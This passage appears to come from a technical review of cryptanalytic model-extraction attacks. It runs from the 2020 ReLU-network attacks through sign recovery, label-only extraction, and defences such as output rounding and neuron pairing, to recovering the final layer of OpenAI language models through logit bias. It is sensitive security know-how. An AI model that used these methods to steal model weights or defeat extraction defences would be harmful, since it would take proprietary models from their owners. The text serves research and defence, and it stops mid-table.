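The method also comes from this comparison. In differential cryptanalysis, a codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ slightly and studies how the results differ. An attacker can study a network the same way, using pairs of inputs on either side of a crease. A block cipher passes a message through many similar rounds, and codebreakers often attack a version with only a few rounds before attempting the full cipher. Carlini's team treats a network's layers like rounds, starting with a network that has no hidden layer, which is a linear model, then adding one layer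 and then more.

Ciphers hide small differences much better than ReLU networks do. In a good cipher, changing one bit of the message changes about half the bits of the output, so the difference between two outputs looks random. On any one facet of a ReLU network, a small change in the input causes a proportional change in the answer, which lets an extractor measure slopes.

The paper lists some ways the analogy fails. A cipher returns as much text as it receives, whereas a network may turn hundreds of numbers into one. This makes the network more like a message authentication code, a short tag computed from a message and a key to show that nobody has altered the message. Networks also use rounded decimals rather than the exact arithmetic of ciphers, and much of the work in the 2020 attack goes into controlling the rounding errors.

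### Peeling off one layer at a time

In a network with several hidden layers, the extractor recovers the first layer, calculates that layer's output for any input, and then attacks the rest as a shorter network. Carlini's team calls this "peeling off" a layer, but it is harder than it sounds.

A search along a line finds critical points from every layer, mixed together, but the extractor can separate them because a first-layer neuron's crease is straight, so its weight ratios are the same wherever they are measured. Creases from deeper layers bend. Suppose two first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1). When x₁ is negative, the deeper neuron's crease is the line x₂ = 1, and the apparent weights are 0 and 1. When x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the crease is x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the apparent weights are 1 and 1. The extractor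 therefore measures the ratios at many critical points and keeps those that appear more than once.

The extractor also can't choose the second layer's inputs directly, because they are the first layer's outputs. For any given input, about half the first-layer neurons output 0, so the second-layer weights on those outputs don't affect the answer. Each critical point of a second-layer neuron therefore reveals only some of its weights, up to scale, and the extractor has to combine several partial results. For example, if a neuron has four inputs, one critical point might give its first three weights as 1, 2 and 4, and another might give its last three as 4, 8 and 6. Both results include the second and third weights, which are 2 and 4 in the first result and 4 and 8 in the second. Halving the second result makes them match, so the full row is 1, 2, 4 and 3. If no single scaling had made them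 match, the two critical points would have belonged to different neurons.

Finding the signs takes the most computation. The test in the worked example requires an input that changes one neuron's sum without changing the others. Such an input may not exist when a layer has more neurons than inputs, which Carlini and colleagues say is true of almost all interesting networks. Their fallback is to try every combination of signs and check whether the next layer could produce the critical points they have found. This needs few extra queries, but the computation doubles with each added neuron. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, which a computer can check easily, but a layer of 128 has about 3 × 10³⁸, which is far too many to check.

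Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. The basic method recovers the first layer with errors of around one in a million and the second with errors of around one in ten thousand. By the third, the recovered weights can be too inaccurate to continue. So the team refines each layer before moving on. It uses the rough weights to calculate where a neuron's critical points should be, which takes no queries. It then searches near those places for the true critical points and solves for the weights again. This typically reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better.

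### The 2020 results

The table shows all six networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted, including the two already mentioned, with the largest parameter error measured as before.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
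| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

The paper lists 420 weights for 10-20-20-1, but the layer sizes give 10 × 20 + 20 × 20 + 20 = 620.

These errors are tiny, and the team got them without any training, but the networks are tiny too. The largest one with more than one hidden layer has 4,020 weights, about 1/25 as many as the largest with a single hidden layer. Only 10-20-20-1 has a layer wider than the one before it, so the table contains a single example of the hard case for recovering signs, with layers of 20 neurons. The table doesn't show that the method would work on a deep network with layers of hundreds of neurons.

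Deeper networks also took more queries per weight. The 784-128-1 network took about 30, 80-40-20-1 took about 92, and 10-10-10-1 took about 312.

The paper's claim that its attack needs 100 times fewer queries than earlier work holds for the deeper networks. A method by David Rolnick and Konrad Körding used about 4 million queries on the 10-10-10-1 network and failed to recover the 10-20-20-1 network in ten attempts. For networks with one hidden layer, the 2020 attack used 2 to 2.5 times as many queries as the 2019 one but was far more precise.

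### What the extractor needs

Carlini's team assumes that the extractor knows the architecture. This is a mild assumption for a network with one hidden layer, because every neuron switches once along a long enough line, so the extractor can count the neurons by counting the creases. The assumption is stronger for deeper networks, where a single neuron can switch several times along the same line.

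The extractor must also be free to choose its inputs. It has to take very small steps, and may have to go far from ordinary inputs to find every crease. Jagielski's team, following Milli and colleagues, suggests searching a distance of up to h² in each direction along the line. For h = 128 neurons that is 16,384, while a pixel's brightness normally runs from 0 to 1. An image service that accepted only ordinary picture files would rule out both the tiny steps and the distant inputs. The extractor would then miss any neuron that never switches within the allowed range. Such a neuron adds only a plain weighted sum there, so a copy could still match the original on every input the service accepts.

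The answers have to be complete and precise. Both teams assume that the victim returns its raw output as a 64-bit number, which has about 16 significant digits. Suppose the extractor takes a step of one millionth where the slope is 6. The answer changes by 0.000006, and a service that rounds its answers to four decimal places would usually show no change. Larger steps help, but they are more likely to cross another crease. Adding random noise to the answers causes similar trouble, and both teams say it would break their attacks as published. Later attacks do without some of these conditions but have other drawbacks.

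The only assumption Carlini and colleagues regard as fundamental is that the activation function is ReLU or another function made of straight pieces. A smooth activation function has no creases, so the slope changes gradually and there is no jump to measure. They played down this limitation by writing that all state-of-the-art models used functions made of straight pieces. That claim was already too strong in 2020, because the language models BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, which looks like ReLU with the kink rounded off. Google released BERT in 2018, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019.

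## How far does exact recovery reach beyond small networks?

The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues worked on fully connected ReLU networks whose architecture the extractor knew. The extractor could send any input and read the raw output to about 16 digits. Even so, it had to search through sign combinations, whose number doubled with each extra neuron. Cryptographers have since removed most of these limits, but each paper tends to drop one and keep the rest. As a result, the largest network recovered, the deepest, and the one recovered from the least informative outputs are three different networks.

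### Signs without trying every combination

Before determining the signs, the extractor knows each neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common multiplier, which may be negative. Cryptographers call these scaled values the neuron's signature.

Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found a way to determine each neuron's sign separately. From one of the neuron's critical points, the extractor takes equal small steps in opposite directions, along the line that changes the neuron's sum the most. The output usually changes more on the neuron's active side, because the neuron affects later layers only there.

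Suppose a step toward the target neuron's active side changes the output by 2 through the other neurons and by 5 through the target neuron, for a total of 7. The opposite step changes the output by −2, because the target neuron is inactive there, so the larger change correctly identifies the active side. If the other neurons contributed −4 instead of 2, the changes would be 1 and 4, and the test would pick the wrong side. The extractor therefore repeats the test at many critical points and takes the majority result.

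The work now grows polynomially with a layer's width. Doubling the width multiplies the work by a roughly fixed factor, whereas in the 2020 search it squared the number of combinations. The team tested the method on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding the signs took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

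This network is much larger than any in the 2020 paper, but the team did not recover it from its outputs alone. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiments assumed the extractor already had correct signatures for every layer.

### Past the third layer

Nobody could recover those signatures at the time. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark by Foerster and colleagues, which found that signature recovery, a step researchers had considered solved, was the main obstacle. The published methods stopped recovering correct weights after the third hidden layer. For some neurons, the majority vote on signs also stayed undecided no matter how many critical points the extractor tried.

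Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. One is that the extractor may have too few independent equations to determine the weights. A small change to the input reaches the fourth layer only through the neurons that are active in the first three. If few are active in any of those layers, the fourth layer's inputs can change in only a few ways. For example, suppose a neuron has two active inputs, and every available change raises both by the same amount. This can reveal that the two weights add up to 3, but not whether they are 1 and 2 or 0 and 3. The 2020 method solved the equations anyway and returned a wrong signature. The new method looks for more independent equations before solving them.

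The other cause is interference from deeper layers. The 2020 attack kept a signature if it turned up at more than one critical point, assuming that bent creases from deeper layers would give a different result each time. But two critical points of a deeper neuron give matching results when all the neurons in between have the same on-off pattern at both points, and those results look like a neuron in the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues filter out these false signatures. They also combine two of the polynomial sign methods, which removes the need for exhaustive search.

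The complete attack was tested on networks with eight hidden layers. On those with eight neurons per layer, it recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within about 0.04% of the original's on 73% of the input space. This is an advance in depth, but the networks are very narrow. With 784 inputs, such a network has 6,728 weights, and 6,272 of them are in the first layer, which the older methods could already handle.

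### Labels instead of scores

All of these attacks use raw outputs, which commercial services rarely return. Labels contain much less information, but an extractor can still find precisely where they change. If one image is labeled "cat" and another "dog", the extractor can repeatedly halve the line between them and locate the change to 15 digits in about 50 queries. The inputs where two labels tie form the decision boundary, which is flat within each facet of a ReLU network and usually bends where it crosses a neuron's crease.

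Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, were the first to use this for exact recovery. They measured the direction of the boundary on different facets. Each direction reveals a combination of the weights of whichever neurons are active there, and for a network with n neurons, n + 1 well-chosen facets reveal all the weights. The costs are roughly

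queries: d × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε)

computation: n × 2^(n² + n + k)

where d is the number of inputs, k the number of hidden layers and ε the precision the extractor wants. For ten neurons in one layer, the second formula gives about 10³⁴ steps. The paper reports recovering networks with up to 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core, but with costs like these, such a network must have had very few neurons and a very long list of inputs. The attack also handles only models that give yes-or-no answers.

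Nicholas Carlini, Adi Shamir and three co-authors removed the exponential running time in a paper at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, with an attack that uses the bends in the decision boundary. In a network with three inputs, the boundary is a folded sheet, and each fold runs along the crease of one neuron. A first-layer crease is a plane, and many planes contain any one line, so it takes two non-parallel folds from the same neuron to determine the plane. If the folds run in the directions (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), the only direction at right angles to both is (1, 1, 1), so the neuron gives its three inputs equal weight.

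The extractor doesn't know which folds belong to the same neuron, so it has to compare them in pairs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2025 paper's admission that a simple version would have to compare a million folds with each other, which would take weeks. The 2025 paper's timings leave out this step.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) add in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the 2025 team had full access to the internals of the trained networks on which it tested its sign method. The team later published a complete attack using only labels, but the target was an artificial network whose weights did not come from training.

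A more basic question is whether the attack really runs in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) point out in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the polynomial-time claim assumes every neuron is equally likely to be on or off, but trained networks also contain neurons that are almost always on. The crease of such a neuron is so hard to reach that the extractor may never find a fold on it, and the neuron's missing weights then spoil the calculations for the next layer.

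Their solution works because an always-active ReLU passes its input through unchanged. If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(x + 10) is just x + 10, and a neuron in the next layer that gives it a weight of 2 receives 2x + 20. The extractor can therefore skip the hidden neuron and work out how the next layer depends on x directly. The copy is correct on any input that keeps every always-on neuron on and every always-off neuron off. If there are ten such neurons and each breaks this pattern on at most one input in 10,000, the copy is correct on at least 99.9% of inputs.

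Ito and colleagues also called both their attack and the 2025 one "entirely theoretical", because the analysis ignores rounding errors that grow from layer to layer. Their 2026 paper partly answers this objection with a sign test that reuses the folds already collected. On a neuron's active side, its weights tilt the decision boundary, so the angle between the boundary and the neuron's weight direction varies more from fold to fold. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the test got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five, using 50 folds per neuron.

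With this test, Ito and colleagues extracted networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on handwritten digits or clothing pictures, using only the labels the networks output. They recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always off. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs, but random inputs don't resemble the images these networks normally classify, so this is weak evidence of agreement on real images. *Normal Alignment* (2026), published the same month, proposes another sign test for labels and also claims to avoid any exponential search.

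Labels alone don't show the scale of the scores or an amount added to all of them, so a perfect copy in this setting is one that always gives the same label as the original.

Time and queries are still a problem for wider networks. Chen, Tang and colleagues calculate a rough weight direction from each fold and group the folds whose directions are nearly parallel. With 2,000 folds, this took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the 2025 method. They used this method on the first layer of a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. For the second and third layers they used another quick test, which decides whether two folds belong together from just four boundary directions, one on each side of each fold:

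| Hidden layer | Signatures recovered | Queries | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 64 | 21 million | 0.05 |
| Second | All 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 |
| Third | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 |

The team stopped at 26 neurons in the third layer to keep the experiment manageable. At 5,000 requests a minute, 4.9 billion queries would take nearly two years.

### Convolutions and other activation functions

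A convolutional layer slides one set of weights, called the kernel, across the image. Each position of the kernel acts as a separate neuron with its own crease, but all positions share the same weights, so the extractor can combine critical points from anywhere in the image. Max pooling, a common step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch, complicates extraction by adding a new kind of crease where two values in a patch tie for largest. Crossing that crease reveals the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel, and the extractor can solve for the kernel from several such differences.

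Chen, Tang and colleagues used only labels to recover the convolutional layers of a max-pooling version of LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network from the 1990s. The attack took about 2.1 billion queries and 12.7 hours, and the largest error in any parameter was about 10⁻¹¹. An earlier attack using raw outputs took 42 hours but only about 160 million queries. The label-only attack shows that max pooling doesn't prevent recovery, but LeNet-5's two convolutional layers contain only 2,550 weights, so it doesn't show that the method works on a modern image model. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites work that uses raw outputs on deeper networks similar to the VGG image classifiers.

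Some activation functions other than ReLU also have a kink. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of turning them into zero, so its slope still jumps at zero and much of the method carries over. Researchers have also published attacks on networks with non-linear activation functions. According to Liu and colleagues, Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a network with sigmoid activations, which are smooth S-shaped curves, determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes. This suggests that smoothness alone can't hide the weights. But the theorem assumes someone knows the function exactly, and an extractor has only a limited number of rounded answers.

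### When the architecture is secret

Until recently, nearly all of these attacks assumed the extractor knew the number of layers and their widths. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover both, along with the weights, from the raw outputs of a fully connected ReLU network (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*).

The extractor guesses a layer's width, starting at 1, and runs part of the ordinary attack to test the guess. If the guess is too high, each neuron recovered in the next layer has weights that end in zeros, one for each extra neuron guessed. With a true width of 10 and a guess of 12, for instance, the last two weights are zero. A second check uses the sign test. The extractor constructs two inputs, one on each side of a neuron's crease, and compares their outputs with the output on the crease. If the guess is right, exactly one of the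 two outputs matches, but if it is too low, neither does.

The extractor also needs to detect when it has reached the last hidden layer, so that it can stop. For a neuron in that layer, the jump has the same size everywhere along the crease, because no later neuron can switch and change it, whereas in earlier layers the size varies from place to place.

Liu, Ma and colleagues do the same for convolutional networks. A recovered weight vector has non-zero entries only where the kernel touches the image, so a 5 by 5 block of them means a 5 by 5 kernel. The distance between neighbouring blocks gives the kernel's step size, and the number of distinct kernels gives the number of output channels. The team exactly recovered the architecture of every network it tested, from raw outputs or labels, with only a few extra queries.

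Hiding the layer sizes therefore gives little protection once the weights of such networks can be recovered. In both papers, though, the extractor knows the general type of network, such as fully connected with ReLUs.

### A network that defeats every method

No extraction method can be fast on every network, as Jagielski and colleagues proved with the network described earlier, which outputs 0 except inside one tiny box. They built the box from three ReLUs per input:

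T(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2·ReLU(x − (a + b)/2)

This function is shaped like a tent. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, it is 0 up to 0.2, rises to 0.1 at 0.3, falls back to 0 at 0.4 and stays there. For two inputs, the network adds two tents, subtracts 0.1 and applies one more ReLU. Neither tent is higher than 0.1, so the result is positive only if both inputs are inside their tents. The same construction works for k inputs with 3k ReLUs in the first layer.

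The bound is about pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values each input can take, because the box can be in about pᵏ places and a query that returns 0 rules out at most one of them.

The first-layer neurons have long, straight creases, as usual. But the last ReLU is off everywhere outside the box, so none of the creases affects the output there. Every fast attack therefore depends on the victim network having creases that affect its output.

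That condition is easy to meet with one hidden layer, where no later neuron can hide a crease. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives a polynomial-time method for such networks that assumes only that the weights contain no special coincidences. The method also covers most networks with two hidden layers if the first has fewer neurons than there are inputs and fewer than the second hidden layer. The 2025 attack using labels assumes instead that neurons switch on and off often.

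The lower bound applies to a copy that must be correct on every input. For k = 10 and 8-bit pixels, an extractor who never finds the box would have a copy that is wrong on only about one input in 10²⁴. A thief wouldn't care about that error, but someone checking a model for a hidden response to a rare trigger would care a great deal, because the trigger could be the box.

Some networks would be hard to copy even approximately. If x and y are 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND and 1 − x computes NOT, so a large enough network can compute any digital circuit, including a cipher whose key is stored in the weights. If the designer also protected the network against inputs between 0 and 1, copying it would mean breaking the cipher. Nobody trains classifiers to work like this, so the argument gives little reason to think they are hard to copy.

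### Compared with deployed models

The table shows the largest or deepest networks in this line of work. I calculated the weight counts from the layer sizes, except for the 1.2 million figure.

| Year | Answers used | Network | Weights | What the extractor recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Raw output | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | All the weights |
| 2023 | Raw output | 3,072 inputs, 8 layers of 256 | 1.2 million | Signs only |
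| 2025 | Raw output | 3,072 inputs, 8 layers of 8 | 25,032 | Almost all the weights |
| 2026 | Label | 784 inputs, 6 layers of 16 | 13,984 | All neurons except those (almost) always off |
| 2026 | Label | LeNet-5, convolutional layers | 2,550 | All the weights in those layers |

The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per weight on the 784-128-1 network. The smallest LLaMA model has 7 billion parameters, about 70,000 times as many as that network. At 30 queries per weight, a model that size would take some 210 billion queries, or about 80 years at 5,000 a minute. Deeper networks have needed more queries per weight, but a service that returned thousands of scores per answer might reduce the number. An extractor could also save time by using many accounts. The difference in scale is mostly a problem of engineering and money, although the cost makes the attack unattractive.

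*Numerical precision* is harder to classify. Nearly all of these attacks assume 64-bit arithmetic, but large models commonly run in 16-bit arithmetic, which has only about three significant digits. In the earlier worked example, the model returned 32 at the input (6, 0). The next larger number in the standard 16-bit format is 32.03, so with a slope of 5, the first input would have to rise by about 0.003 to change the rounded answer. A step of a millionth would leave it unchanged. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that existing query attacks don't apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies.

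In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) recover some of the lost precision by using all of a model's outputs instead of one. When a neuron switches on or off, the slopes of each output jump by a multiple of that neuron's incoming weights. If the incoming weights are 3 and −1 and the outgoing weights are 2, 1 and −1, the jumps are (6, −2), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). Each jump contains a slightly different rounding error, so combining them gives a better estimate without extra queries. The improvement was clearest in 32-bit arithmetic. In lower precision, the refinements sometimes made things worse, because the extractor could no longer reliably detect whether a step had crossed a crease. Better statistics may recover more precision, but no method can recover a difference between weights that rounding removes from every output.

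*Activation functions* are a smaller obstacle in principle, as the work on smooth functions suggests. Transformers are harder because they also multiply values computed from different tokens together, so the network's function is no longer made of flat facets, even with ReLU activations. None of the attacks in the table handles this multiplication.

*Control over inputs* may be the most fundamental gap. Someone querying a language model can send only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can't move an input a millionth of the way from "sofa" to "roof". An ordinary image file gives each pixel one of 256 brightness levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest step is about 0.004. When inputs are restricted, different sets of weights can give the same output for every allowed input. If x can only be 0 or 1, then ReLU(x − 0.5) and 0.5x both give 0 and 0.5, so no number of queries could reveal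 whether the network has a crease at x = 0.5. The extractor could still build a copy that matches on every allowed input, but its weights might differ from the owner's.

### Rounding the answers

These attacks measure very small changes in a model's answers, so an owner might try to stop them by rounding each answer. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, found that rounding to the nearest multiple of 2⁻³¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, made the 2020 attack fail completely. The rounding changed answers by about one part in ten billion on average, so customers wouldn't notice.

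But the extractor can reduce the effect of rounding by taking longer steps. Rounding can shift the difference between two answers by up to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which could make the measured slope wrong by 0.5 with a step of 10⁻⁹, but by at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ with a step of 0.01. According to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same team used longer steps in an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, and recovered the models again.

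Coarser rounding would force the extractor to take even longer steps, which are more likely to cross a second crease, but it would also give customers worse answers. I expect rounding to work better for large networks, whose facets tend to be smaller, although nobody has tested this on a large model. Rounding can't fully protect small networks, because extractors have recovered such networks from labels, which are about as coarse as an answer can be.

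### Making neurons look alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed changing the weights during training. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (sum of squared differences between paired neurons' weights)

The penalty makes the neurons in each pair more alike, and λ sets its strength. If two neurons switch at the same time, the jump in slope mixes their weights, so the extractor can't separate them. Protecting the first layer alone should be enough, because the attack has to recover that layer before it can reach the next. The model also runs as fast as before. In tests, existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

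In the university's announcement of the work (NC State, 2025), Kurian said that the mechanism works, and Aysu predicted that people trying to get around security measures would eventually succeed. A year later, Wu, Liu and colleagues published a way to get around the mechanism.

Neurons with similar weights don't have to switch together. Two neurons that both have weights of (1, 1), but biases of −1 and −1.2, switch at parallel creases about 0.14 apart. A step of a millionth can't cross both, so the extractor could still measure each neuron separately, and the attack failed for a different reason.

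The 2020 method collects partial signatures from many critical points, then groups those that seem to come from the same neuron. It joins two signatures if enough of their weights agree after rescaling. With a threshold of three, it would merge neurons with weights of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9) because their first three weights match. The new rule, SimBreak, finds the scale that best fits all the weights two signatures share, then rejects the match if any large difference remains. It also compares the biases at that scale, which separates neurons with almost identical weights.

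On six protected digit classifiers, changing the rule raised recovery of the first layer's signatures from 0% to 100%, with a largest relative error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The networks were small, and those with two hidden layers had widths from 8 to 64. Making the neurons even more similar probably wouldn't restore the protection, because two neurons with the same weights and bias behave like one neuron with a larger outgoing weight, and the extractor loses nothing by treating them as one.

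Other defences might still work even though Train to Defend failed. Wu, Liu and colleagues left out query limits, monitoring and noise added to the answers. Monitoring might catch an extractor who sends long runs of nearly identical inputs, because that looks unusual. These measures make extraction slower or more conspicuous, but they don't make the weights any harder to work out from accurate answers.

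### Finishing a partial extraction by training

An extractor who gets only some of a network's weights might train the rest on the victim's labels. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combine exact recovery and cloning this way in *Extraction meets Distillation*, an October working draft. They recover the weight directions of as many neurons as they can, estimate the biases, and then train the remaining parameters with the recovered directions held fixed.

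The idea is sensible, because a clone that starts with some of the right weights has less to learn. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the copies did better on three measures of agreement than copies made by cloning alone, but they gave the same label as the victim only 56.4% and 58.3% of the time. On the two smallest artificial networks, agreement was between 98.9% and 99.9%.

An outsider could not yet carry out this attack. The intended attacker sees only labels, but the experiments also used the victim's gradients, hidden values and true weights to find and check the directions. The authors acknowledge this and call the method "assisted extraction". The results show how useful a partial recovery could be to a cloner, but until someone repeats them without that help, they don't show that an outsider can get one.

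The draft's most useful result is that finding the signs without using the victim's weights made them less accurate, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the victim because training had compensated for the wrong weights. A hybrid copy can therefore contain some of the victim's real weights alongside others that merely produce similar answers, and you can't tell which are which from a high agreement score.

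## What has been recovered from commercial language models?

The attacks on small ReLU networks start from the input and need finer adjustments to it than a language model's customers can make. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues started from the output instead. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two of its models for less than $20, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

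### Two numbers behind four scores

The last layer of a language model multiplies the hidden vector by the matrix W to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The number of entries in the hidden vector, h, is the model's width, or hidden dimension. A model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 calculates all 100,000 logits from the same 4,096 numbers.

In the example about the cat, h is 2 and the rows of W are (0, 1) for "mat", (1, 0) for "sofa" and (2, −1) for "roof". Add a fourth word, "moon", with the row (1, −1). If the hidden vectors for three prompts are (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, −5), the logits are:

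| Prompt | mat | sofa | roof | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sat on the | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The cat climbed onto the | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The rocket landed on the | −5 | −1 | 3 | 4 |

Two rules hold in every row:

roof = 2 × sofa − mat

moon = sofa − mat

So the logits for "mat" and "sofa" always determine the other two. Someone who sees the logits but not W can work out both rules from the first two prompts and check them on the third. If the hidden vector had three numbers, the third prompt's logits would almost certainly not have fit those rules.

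The rows are related as well, since the third equals the second minus three times the first. The rank of a table is the largest number of rows you can pick without any of them being a combination of the others. Here it is 2, and adding more prompts would not raise it. A customer can therefore find h by collecting answers until the rank stops rising. This takes more than h prompts and scores for more than h tokens, but not scores for the whole vocabulary.

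Most interfaces return log probabilities, which shift every score in a row by the same constant. The first rule still holds because both sides shift equally, but the second fails. Finlayson and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting each row's average, which leaves a table of rank at most h.

### Counting when the numbers are rounded

Because of rounding, no row is in practice an exact combination of the others, so a strict count of the rank would be far too high. Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, avoids this problem by splitting a table into a sum of simple patterns and measuring the size of each one, called its singular value. A table of rank 2 has exactly two singular values above zero.

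The singular values of the table above are about 7.49, 3.98 and 0. If rounding changed the roof score in the last row from 3 to 3.01, the third value would become about 0.002. A strict count of nonzero values would then give a rank of 3, but the third value is some two thousand times smaller than the second, so it is plainly noise. Carlini's team sorts the singular values from largest to smallest and takes the width to be the number of values before the largest proportional drop.

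They show this on Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048. With 1,024 prompts, they found 1,024 sizeable singular values, because each new answer still added information. The number stopped growing beyond 2,048 prompts.

### A matrix in unknown coordinates

The same calculation also gives the last layer, but in altered form. Reading the first two rows of the logits table by column gives each word a pair of numbers: (2, 1) for "mat", (1, 2) for "sofa", (0, 3) for "roof" and (−1, 1) for "moon". These pairs form a new matrix, W̃. A model with W̃ as its last layer would give the right logits for the three prompts if its hidden vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−3, 1). If the owner switched to W̃ and adjusted the rest of the network to produce those hidden vectors, customers could not detect the change.

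The two matrices are related by

W̃ = W · G

where G is a 2 × 2 table with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). The customer has W̃ but knows neither W nor G. In general G has h × h entries, which is why researchers say that the attack recovers W "up to an h × h transformation". It is the same kind of ambiguity as the arbitrary scale of a ReLU neuron, but much larger. For the smallest LLaMA model, G would have about 16.8 million entries, against 131 million in W.

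The change of coordinates preserves linear relationships between words, so roof = 2 × sofa − mat also holds for the rows of W̃. However, lengths and angles change. The rows for "mat" and "sofa" are at right angles in W but only about 37 degrees apart in W̃, so W̃ alone doesn't show how similar two tokens are inside the model. Neither matrix shows how the network gets from a prompt to a hidden vector.

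G can be narrowed down because most modern models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which puts all the hidden vectors on a sphere. W turns the sphere into an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid to the logits determines G apart from a rotation. The fit has h(h + 1)/2 unknowns, or about 8.4 million at a width of 4,096, and Carlini's team had no efficient way to solve such large systems. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) solved the fit for a toy model with a width of 64 and matched the true matrix to the limit of the computer's precision. The rotation can't be found from the logits, because rotating W and the hidden vectors together leaves every logit unchanged.

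Storing weights in 4 or 8 bits may give an extractor one more clue, because only the right coordinates would make every entry of W one of the few values the format allows. Carlini's team points out that searching for those coordinates is NP-hard in general, and nobody has shown that it is feasible for a real model.

### Tests on models with public weights

Carlini's team tried the method first on open-weight models, treating them as closed and comparing the results with the published weights.

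| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The error is the typical gap between a recovered weight and the true one. A matrix of random numbers would have an error of about 2 × 10⁻², more than 30 times the worst figure in the table. But the team calculated the errors after using the true weights to find the best G. The errors therefore measure the recovered matrix's accuracy given G, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

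The method's one clear miss was GPT-2 Small, whose hidden vectors are 768 numbers wide but vary in only 757 directions at ordinary precision. In 64-bit arithmetic they vary in all 768, but the last dozen or so directions hardly matter. The method measures how many directions a model uses, which is usually the same as the width its designers chose.

Lower numerical precision didn't protect LLaMA 7B. The attack recovered the same width from its 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions with the same number of queries.

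### Rebuilding the hidden scores

These tests used complete logits. OpenAI's customers saw only the top five log probabilities, but they could also set a logit bias. A large bias brings an unlikely token into the top five, and subtracting the bias gives the token's original logit relative to that of the most likely token. By repeating this in batches across the vocabulary, a customer could recover all the logits, up to a constant added to every one. This took about one query for every four tokens.

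Hiding the scores only slowed the method down. A customer who sees just the chosen token can still measure how much bias "moon" needs before the model picks it over "mat". For the first prompt in the example, that bias is 3, the gap between their logits. The team's best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per token.

### Five OpenAI models

Carlini's team ran the attack on five models that OpenAI was selling on 1 January 2024.

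| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
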